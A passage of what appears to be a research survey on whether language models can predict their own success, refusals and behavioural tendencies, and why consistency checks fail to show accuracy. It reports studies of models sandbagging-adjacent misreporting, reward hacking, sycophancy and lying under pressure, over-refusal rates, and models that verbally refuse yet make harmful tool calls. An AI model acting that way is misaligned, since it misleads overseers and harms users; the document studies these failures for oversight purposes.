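Giving models a summary of their record seems to help less than letting them fail. In 597 two-part tasks, Wang counted how often a model attempted a part in one of its weak domains without help and got it wrong. The rate was 60.0% at first and 60.5% when the model could see its own scores. Telling the model to act on the scores reduced the rate to 51.4%. When outside software decided which parts the model could attempt, the rate fell to 14.3%.

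Much of that last drop follows from the design, because parts that the software sends elsewhere cannot count as the model's failures. If whoever receives those parts gets only half of them right, overall success rises from 37% to 48%, a much smaller gain.

### During the work

A good estimate should change as the work proceeds. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target for an agent's confidence $c_t$ at step $t$ as

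$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the agent eventually succeeds and $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far. An agent that has just seen an important test fail should usually lower its estimate. Giving the same number at every step would be consistent, but the agent would be ignoring what it had learned.

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the task. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting different reasoning settings as separate models.

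All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, though the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination between successes and failures improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, where it eventually caught up. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

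Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work instead. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. Claude actually succeeded on 27% of the tasks and GPT on 35%.

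For these two models, the drop in confidence was almost useless for deciding which runs to stop, because it was similar whether the run succeeded or failed. Gemini's estimates did become more informative, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. The results may differ from Sonnet's because the prompt told the judging agent to look for signs of confusion, or because the judge had not done the work itself.

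### Asking the model to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before the work began and after it was finished. Beforehand, the estimating agent could read the project's files but could not run or change anything. Afterward, it could also see the finished patch. In a third version, they prompted the agent to search the patch for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
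|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
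| ECE after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

For all three models, the estimates made with less information separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary review did, though the differences are not statistically significant with only 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, which involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent at first estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of an option in the browser's engine. After seeing the patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

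Searching for bugs brought the estimates closer to the actual success rates. In another task where the patch also failed, an ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The agent looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave out the new information, and gave it a 25% chance.

The patch was the same under both prompts, so a test of context consistency would penalize the model for moving from 85% to 25%, even though the lower estimate was closer to the truth. The disagreement is still a useful warning, but an overseer who trained the model to give the same number under both prompts might end up with 85% every time. A rewording that adds nothing should not change an estimate, but a prompt that leads the model to examine the work more closely may. The bug search took almost twice as many steps as ordinary review, so the prompt changed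 how the model worked as well as the wording of the question.

Not all of the improvement came from closer examination, however. GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed. This improved its calibration only because most of the patches failed. If 75% had worked, its original average of 73% would have been about right and the new average of 61% would have been worse. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points for failing patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude by 16 and 8, so looking for bugs may have helped them distinguish the two. Those differences could be due to chance.

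Agreement between the three models was also a poor guide to whether their predictions were correct. Before the agent started work, they agreed on whether it would succeed in 87% of tasks, but 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. This raised the number of tasks on which all three were right from roughly 11 of the 100 to 17.

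### Confidence that stays high when the wording changes

Smaller rewordings often leave stated confidence almost unchanged, even when it is badly wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and then to give their confidence. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, but their average confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

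The models gave their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1 in one version of the question and as a percentage in the other. All five were overconfident in both versions, and for four of them the results differed by less than 10 points between versions. They were less overconfident on easier benchmarks. A habit of answering "about 90%" would explain this, because that number is roughly right for an easy test and far too high for a hard one.

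Some of this stability may come from inside the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the components of Qwen2.5-3B that contribute most to its inflated confidence, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the confidence question. Three or four of the top five components were the same each time.

Wording can also affect whether a model gives a usable number. On three of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five benchmarks, Mistral-7B almost never stated a confidence they could read when given one of five prompt versions. An overseer who discarded the replies without a readable confidence could get a good consistency score from the few that remained.

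Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three measures that can be computed without knowing which answers are correct. Robustness is how little the confidence changes when the prompt changes but the answer does not. If $c_{i,1}, c_{i,2}, \dots$ are the confidence scores for question $i$ under different prompts that led to equivalent answers, then

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Std}(c_{i,1}, c_{i,2}, \dots)$$

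Stability uses the same formula, but the prompt stays fixed and the scores belong to sampled answers that mean the same thing. Sensitivity is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \Delta_i^{\text{different}} - \Delta_i^{\text{same}} \rvert$$

Here $\Delta_i^{\text{same}}$ is the average gap in confidence within the largest group of equivalent answers, and $\Delta_i^{\text{different}}$ is the average gap between that group and the smallest one. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon" as answers to the same question, its stability is a perfect 1 and its sensitivity is 0.

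The researchers tested 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 0.98 for both robustness and stability but only 0.07 for sensitivity. It was also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61. On SciQ, a set of science questions, robustness and stability were about the same, but the ECE was only 0.15. An overseer who saw only robustness and stability could not have known that the models' confidence was much less reliable on PopQA.

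Low sensitivity in this sense matters more for reviewing answers than for forecasting success, because a forecast is made before the answer exists. P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model will know an answer, depends only on the question. Its sensitivity was 0.00, but its AUROC on PopQA was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence. The robustness test also used fairly minor wording changes, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question".

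Bigger changes to the format can produce very different results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models expressed confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing to answer or pass. When they had that choice, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero.

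If the three formats measured the same confidence, they should have ranked the questions similarly. The researchers decided in advance that the rank correlations should be at least 0.60. They were 0.13 between the number and the label, −0.07 between the number and the choice, and 0.25 between the label and the choice.

The models' choices also directly contradicted their stated confidence. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 67% confident. But when the models had stated a confidence of 90 or higher, they still passed 26.8% of the time.

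These results are compatible with the steady overconfidence in the other studies. About 87% of the confidence numbers were 90 or higher, so the average could stay high under any numerical wording even if the small differences between questions were mostly noise. An overseer would find the model consistent in its average confidence but not in how it ranked the questions by confidence.

*I-CALM* (2026) found that the calibration and Brier scores of GPT-4o mini's stated confidence hardly changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompt or used a different number scale. Those scores are averages over many questions, so they could hide changes on individual ones. The result also may not hold for other models.

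Confidence can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer to a model either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asks how likely it is to be correct. Chat models are more confident when the answer appears to be their own, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes in a review of such effects. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so the difference in confidence is a failure of context consistency and cannot be explained by a difference in the task.

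Despite these problems, some tests reward stability itself. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) include it in their measure of self-awareness in *AwarenessBench*. They ask a model each question, such as its favorite ice cream flavor, ten times, then square each answer's share of the responses and add the squares. A model that answers vanilla seven times and chocolate three times scores $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. One that always answers vanilla scores 1, whether or not it has anything like a preference.

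### Acting on a judgment and keeping it under challenge

An accurate judgment is of limited use if the model does not act on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 altered versions of Terminal-Bench tasks that were impossible to complete properly. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The correct response was to abandon the task and explain why.

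GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but handled only 26 as required, which meant identifying the obstacle, not inventing a result, formally abandoning the task and giving the correct reason. Some of the other 28 cases may therefore be failures to follow the procedure rather than attempts to continue despite the obstacle. Identifying the obstacle also shows knowledge of the task more than self-knowledge, because no agent could have completed these tasks.

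The researchers then used an automated search to improve the agent's harness, the instructions and software that control how a model works on a task, without changing the model itself. They compared two of the resulting harnesses on new customer service tasks for a simulated shop. When asked separately how likely each task was to be possible, the agent distinguished possible from impossible tasks about equally well with both harnesses, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.83. But it completed 28% of the possible tasks with one harness and 59% with the other.

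To see whether the agent would keep its judgment under challenge, Chen and colleagues asked it once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. They scored the response as

$$\text{CRA} = P(\text{right after} \mid \text{wrong before}) - P(\text{wrong after} \mid \text{right before})$$

A model scores 0 if it either never changes its judgments or always changes them. In the customer service tasks, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones, for a score of 0.55. Each correction would have lowered its score on a measure of consistency.

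Results were worse on the terminal tasks. Of the runs in which the agent had abandoned an impossible task, 13% did not meet all the requirements after the challenge, and none of the other runs improved. The researchers used a stricter standard after the challenge than before, which may explain some of the losses. The challenge also led the agent to give up on a few possible tasks, 12 of 347 in customer service and 2 of 86 in the terminal. Repeated or hostile objections could well have a larger effect than a single neutral question.

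## Predicting refusals

Whether a model refuses a request depends on which requests it learned to treat as unacceptable during training. No developer can list all of these, so a model's own predictions about what it will refuse could be useful.

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud, privacy and hate speech. Each topic had requests at five harm levels, from clearly safe (level 1) through borderline (level 3) to clearly harmful (level 5). Two paraphrases of each request brought the total to 900 wordings. For each wording, a model predicted whether it would refuse, gave its confidence from 1 to 5 and rated how harmful the request was. It then received the same wording in a fresh context, and an automated classifier labeled its reply as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Full and partial refusals counted as refusing.

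### Sensitivity and criterion

A model can predict its refusals badly because it can't tell which requests it will refuse, or because it predicts refusal too often or too rarely. Signal detection theory separates these problems. It treats the model as if it gave each request a score and predicted refusal whenever the score passed a threshold. The scores form two bell curves, one for the requests it will refuse and one for those it will answer. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the curves in units of their spread, and the criterion $c$ is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them.

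Both come from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of refused requests for which the model predicted refusal. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted refusal. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion $p$ of the curve below it. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Since $z(0.95) \approx 1.645$ and $z(0.10) \approx -1.282$, its sensitivity is $1.645 + 1.282 \approx 2.93$ and its criterion is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1.645 - 1.282) \approx -0.18$. A sensitivity of 0 means that the predictions don't separate the two kinds of request at all. A negative criterion means that the model leans toward predicting refusal.

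| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama predicted refusal so readily that it had the lowest accuracy despite its high sensitivity. With the same sensitivity but no bias toward either prediction (a criterion of 0), it would have been right about 95% of the time. Its published scores imply that it predicted refusal for about 99% of the requests it refused and 22% of those it answered. Another result in the paper is a 31% error rate on requests it almost always answered, which doesn't fit the 22%, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

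High accuracy on this test need not involve self-knowledge, because the models may simply have recognized which requests most AI systems refuse. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. Sonnet 4's other scores fit these rates if it answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5. In that case, a rule that predicted refusal at levels 4 and 5 and compliance at the other levels would have been right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4 was. The study did not ask models to predict a generic agent or each other, two controls that Blandfort and Pawar use.

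### Requests that a model refuses only sometimes

Models predicted their refusals much less accurately on requests that they refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2 predicted correctly about 96% of the time on requests it always answered or always refused, but only 66% to 69% of the time on the mixed ones. The Claude models' accuracy was 94% to 100% on the consistent requests and 75% to 79% on the mixed ones. Sensitivity was 0.5 to 2.1 on the mixed requests, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 overall.

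Gondil reports that sensitivity drops by 40% to 75% from clear to mixed requests, but this comparison is unsound. If a model never refuses any request in a group, it has no hit rate there. The standard correction adds half a case to the count, which sets the missing hit rate to 0.5 whatever the model predicted. The sensitivity for that group then depends only on the model's false alarm rate. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on this correction.

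The paper also finds almost no requests that a model refused 40% to 60% of the time, and concludes that models are rarely undecided. But with three replies per request, the refusal rate can normally only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the experiment could hardly have found any such requests.

More replies per request would help, because a single reply is a noisy measure of behavior. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 replies to each of 876 harmful requests from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the temperature and the random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one kind of reply (refusal, partial compliance or compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single reply matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time, so a perfect forecast of that verdict would seem wrong about one time in ten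 if checked against a single reply. Larger models may be steadier, and some of the variation came from the model that judged the replies.

Sonnet 4 made more errors on "likely harmful" requests (20.7% at level 4) than on borderline ones (9.0% at level 3), because it almost always answered the borderline ones. Of its 63 errors, 60 were false alarms. The effect of topic varied by model. The Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech, which was GPT-5.2's worst topic, at 82.2% accuracy.

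### Sending uncertain cases to a human

Confidence-based routing, Gondil's plan to send a model's less confident predictions to a person, would work for some models and fail for others. The last column below follows from the other figures in the paper:

| Model | Share of predictions at top confidence | Accuracy at top confidence | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 98.3% | about 80% |
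| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 76.3% | about 94% |

For Sonnet 4.5, the best-calibrated model, a person who reviewed the least confident 15% of predictions would see about two-thirds of the errors. Llama's less confident predictions were the more accurate ones, so reviewing the least confident 21% would expose only about 6% of its errors. GPT-5.2's confidence was nearly useless for choosing which predictions to review, because 87% of all its predictions and 80% of its errors came at top confidence.

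Routing also works poorly if a model rarely uses the middle of the confidence scale. In the multiple-choice tests of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always gave either about 25% (chance with four options) or 80% to 100%.

### Would a consistency check have caught Llama's bias?

Consistency probably doesn't earn trust in an AI's predictions of its own refusals. Rewording changes a prediction mainly when a request's score is close to the threshold for predicting a refusal, so a consistency check shows how many requests are near it but not whether the threshold is in the right place.

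A calculation with invented numbers shows that predictions can be consistent without being accurate, so an overseer who ranked models by agreement alone could put the worst predictor first. Suppose a model will refuse half of its requests and has Llama's sensitivity of 3.29, and that rewording accounts for a tenth of the variation in scores among requests of the same kind. With a criterion of 0, the model's predictions are right 95% of the time, and its predictions for two wordings of a request agree about 96% of the time. With Llama's criterion of −0.86, accuracy falls to 89% and agreement to about 94%. With a criterion of −3, accuracy falls to 54%, but agreement rises to about 97% because the model makes nearly the same prediction every time.

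Llama also behaved the most consistently of the four models, though it was the least accurate at predicting its own behavior. Gondil counted 18 of the 300 requests as mixed, so Llama treated the other 94% in nearly the same way every time. The paper attributes this to how often Llama predicted refusal, but the count is based on what Llama did, so its predictions can't explain it.

### Measuring whether the predictions agree

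The paper's consistency figures also describe the models' behavior, not their predictions. For 87% to 89% of requests, the Claude models either refused all three wordings or answered all three, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. Gondil collected a prediction for every wording but does not report how often those predictions agreed across wordings.

If a model refuses one of three wordings of a request and makes the same prediction for all three, at most two of its predictions (67%) can be right. Sonnet 4 was right 75% of the time on its mixed requests, so for at least a quarter of them it must have changed its prediction with the wording and been right every time. For Sonnet 4.5, the share was at least a third. A test that rewarded giving the same prediction for every wording would have penalized these correct predictions.

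An experiment on the consistency of refusal predictions would have to reword the question and the request separately. One part would keep the request fixed and change only the question, for example from "Will you refuse?" to "Will you answer?" or "How likely are you to refuse?". The other part would reword the request and check whether predictions change when the behavior does. Each wording would need perhaps ten or more replies in fresh contexts to estimate its refusal rate. The researchers could then test whether the model predicts its behavior best on the requests where its predictions are most stable, and whether this still holds among requests with the same harm level. Asking the same questions about a generic agent would show how much of any success was specific to the model.

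Zeng and colleagues reworded five kinds of self-prediction question for six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The average score was 0.81 with the original wording and 0.79 to 0.80 with the new wordings. Individual predictions could still have changed without affecting the average much.

In one reported example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly predicted what would make it refuse. It was shown a question about substances that bodybuilders abuse and asked which of three additions to the prompt was most likely to cause a refusal. It chose an instruction to assume the worst about the user's intentions. That instruction led to no refusals in five samples, while a request to format the answer as a list led to one. A single refusal is weak evidence about the effect of formatting, but the model's prediction sounds like what anyone would expect of a cautious AI system.

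### Refusal rules and changing instructions

A model can also state a general rule about what it refuses. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policy on each of 45 categories of harm, then tested them on requests from each. DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed to refuse without exception in 76% of the categories and Llama 3.3 70B in 80%, but their behavior matched their stated rules only 29% and 25% of the time, respectively. For example, DeepSeek said it would always refuse to promote a religion, then complied with all ten such requests. The reasoning model o4-mini followed its rules 80% of the time but gave no usable rule for 29% of the categories.

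An unconditional rule predicts the same behavior however a request is worded. When Mittal altered the harmful requests, for example by putting them in dialect or another language, GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% to 23%, and the other models' rates fell by 19 to 52 percentage points. Part of the drop may be measurement error, because the study detected most refusals by searching for set phrases and could have missed some in other languages. Mittal asked for each policy three times but kept only the longest answer, so the study doesn't report whether the stated rules were consistent either.

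Instructions from a model's deployer can also change how readily it refuses. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied signal detection to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but gave the three most advanced ones no more than 30 requests each. The average criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.30 with prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasized answering. All 13 models shifted in that direction. Sensitivity, the ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, changed much less. At a typical sensitivity of 2.4, this shift in criterion would raise the refusal rate for unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%. A self-prediction made without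 the deployer's instructions could therefore be wrong in deployment even if it was accurate under the researchers' instructions.

### What counts as a refusal

Gondil's results depend heavily on the definition of refusal. When only full refusals count, accuracy changes by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline one part of a request and help with another. Llama's accuracy changes by only 0.3 points. GPT-5.2, which had been nine points ahead of Llama, falls to 56.8%, compared with Llama's 79.7%. The prediction prompt was "Will you refuse to answer this request?", with no mention of whether a partial refusal counted, so some of the apparent errors may come from different interpretations of "refuse".

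Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. In the tests for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. A model with perfect knowledge of its own behavior could still fail to predict the filter's decisions, so a researcher who counted both kinds of refusal would underestimate the model's self-knowledge.

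A model that can use software tools may refuse a request in writing and still carry it out. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out job candidates by gender, along with tools that could carry them out. In 8.57% of the trials with a substantive tool call, the model made a harmful call and also refused or raised an ethical objection. The models that judged the trials disagreed about how many fit this description, but all found some. A model's prediction that it would refuse could therefore match its written reply but not its actions.

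## Describing one's own behavior: stable answers that miss

Researchers have also asked models about tendencies broader than success and refusal, such as how cautious or long-winded they are, how often they give in to pressure and how often they would break a rule. Models' answers are very consistent but often have little to do with how the particular model behaves. This is the strongest evidence that self-descriptions can be consistent without being accurate, although two other studies found that some self-descriptions do help predict behavior.

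### A questionnaire written for AI models

Language models' answers to personality questionnaires designed for people tend to predict the models' behavior poorly. That result is hard to interpret, because traits such as extraversion may not describe how AI models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things AI models do, such as adding disclaimers, agreeing with users and declining ambiguous requests. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 each described a situation and offered four possible responses.

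Contreras put each of the 240 statements to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model, in a new conversation every time. A factor analysis, which groups statements that rank the models in similar ways, identified five traits covering 100 of the statements: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

The models' answers were very consistent. Their trait scores in the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with their scores in the last 15. Contreras also calculated Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether the questions about one trait agree with each other:

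$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of statements, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the models' scores on statement $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If scores on different statements are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If all the scores rise and fall together, alpha approaches 1. The lowest alpha for any of the five traits was 0.930.

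Both figures somewhat overstate how steady the answers are. They describe averages over many answers, so a single answer may vary more. Alpha also rises with the number of statements, so the 29 statements about responsiveness needed an average correlation of only about 0.54 with one another to reach 0.972. Contreras had also kept only the statements that fitted a trait well. Even so, an overseer who checked these self-descriptions by repeating the questions would have found almost nothing to worry about.

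Contreras measured behavior by sending each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. One request asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited strong opinions without requiring them. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits, and three AI models rated all 2,500. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings averaged 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

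| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Highest correlation the noise allows | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded. The models barely differed in how they described their own deference. All of them described themselves as not deferential, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5.

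### Why noisy ratings do not explain the gap

People often disagreed about how to rate a single reply, which would weaken any correlation with their ratings. To estimate the reliability of these ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and checked how well the halves agreed. Reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait. Together with the reliability of the self-descriptions, these figures give the ceilings in the table.

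Those ceilings are far above the correlations Contreras found. If the true correlation for guardedness were 0.50, noise would reduce it to about 0.39, but the observed correlation was −0.14, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.16. After correction for noise, four of the five traits still had correlations between −0.18 and 0.26. The human ratings also agreed reasonably well with the AI judges' ratings, which could not happen if the human ratings were mostly noise. People could see that some models were more guarded than others, but the models' self-descriptions did not match what people saw.

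Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the maximum the noise allows, although the interval includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose did not clearly write longer replies (the correlation with words per reply was only 0.12), but they were somewhat more likely to offer further help without being asked (0.35).

The study is small for this kind of comparison. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as the study had, and models from the same developer are not really independent. The interval for boldness runs up to 0.47, so a moderate link for any one trait remains possible, though the results rule out a moderate average link across the five traits. The study also measured behavior on only 20 requests, which may not have brought out every trait.

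Self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for the length and formatting of replies. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant ($p = 0.04$), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. But a developer who checked self-reports only against AI judges could have concluded that this one was accurate.

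### The same traits in another format

The 60 situation questions covered the same 12 areas of behavior as Contreras's statements. In one question, the model gave exactly three bullet points in all four options, which differed only in what it would do next. If a model has a settled view of its own verbosity, it should describe itself similarly in both formats. But the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067.

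Repetition consistency was therefore nearly perfect, but rephrasing consistency disappeared when the format changed. At most one of the two rankings can be close to the truth. An overseer would have had a clear warning of this from comparing the rankings, but none from repeating either set of questions.

The comparison changes more than the wording, because a situation question asks what the model would do in one case and a statement asks about its habits in general. Each area had only five situation questions, so one unusual question could affect the score a lot. Contreras did not test careful paraphrases of the same statement. Contreras also suggests that models may respond to rating scales as if taking a survey and behave differently in open conversation.

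### Predicting how often

A statement such as "I am cautious" does not specify which situations it covers, so Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would show a behavior in specific situations. Their nine evaluations included tests of sycophancy, exam accuracy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points). Each evaluation had between 7 and 33 test conditions, such as the subjects of an exam, and the researchers measured how often the model showed the behavior in each one. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three more capable ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran these three both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

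They simulated 300 pairs of repeat measurements from the observed rates to find the noise ceiling for each entry and evaluation. If the two measurements in a pair correlate at 0.81 on average, a perfect predictor's expected score against either one is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90$. They dropped combinations with a reliability below 0.5 and those where the behavior never occurred, which left 93 of 108.

The models made their predictions with increasing amounts of information. At first they saw only a description of the situation. Then they saw their own measured rates in other conditions. Finally they saw the exact questions from the evaluation, and the researchers averaged their predictions for each question. Average correlations with the measured rates were:

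| What the model saw | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – |
| The exact questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information helped, but even with the exact questions in view, the typical score was only 27% of the noise ceiling.

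Inconsistent predictions can't explain this. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions and compared one half of the predictions with the other, the reliability was 0.8 to 0.95. With a reliability of 0.8 and the lowest ceiling they accepted, a model with perfect self-knowledge would still score above 0.6. The abstract descriptions also don't seem to have made models think of the wrong situations. When the researchers generated new scenarios from the same descriptions, the models' predictions matched behavior in them no better than in the original scenarios for most of the evaluations they checked.

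### Whose behavior the predictions describe

A correlation of 0.24 might still reflect a little self-knowledge. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same but asked a generic-agent question, about what "capable AI agents in general" would do. If models know something particular about themselves, their predictions should get worse when the question is no longer about them. The generic answers had a correlation of 0.28, slightly higher than the answers about "you", though the difference could be chance.

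The model might have answered the generic question by imagining itself, especially since the description of the situation still addressed it as "you", so the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person and compared the two questions again. With these descriptions, changing the subject of the final question made a difference of 0.01.

The researchers also predicted a model's behavior from the average of what the other models said about themselves. These predictions correlated 0.35 with the model's behavior, well above the 0.24 for its own answers. This comparison favors the other models, because averaging several predictions removes some of their individual errors. Testing each model's answers separately against its own behavior and that of other models avoids this problem. If Llama's predictions came from self-knowledge, they should fit Llama's behavior much better than they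 fit GPT-5.5's. Across all the pairs, predictions correlated 0.27 with the behavior of the model that made them and 0.25 with that of other models.

Given a model's measured history, the model itself predicted its behavior no better than an outside model did. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the tested models, read the same records and predicted the remaining rates with a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the tested models reading their own records.

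The best predictor of all did not involve asking anyone. The average measured behavior of the other models correlated 0.53 with the target model's behavior. On some evaluations, this leaves little for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation belongs to the particular model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation with the other models' average behavior and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If the correlation is 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.90, three-quarters of the variation is specific to the model. The estimate was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little. It was about 0.76 for demographic bias. There was a lot for a model to know about itself on that evaluation, but with the exact questions in view, the question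 about "you" and the question about AI agents in general both scored 0.26.

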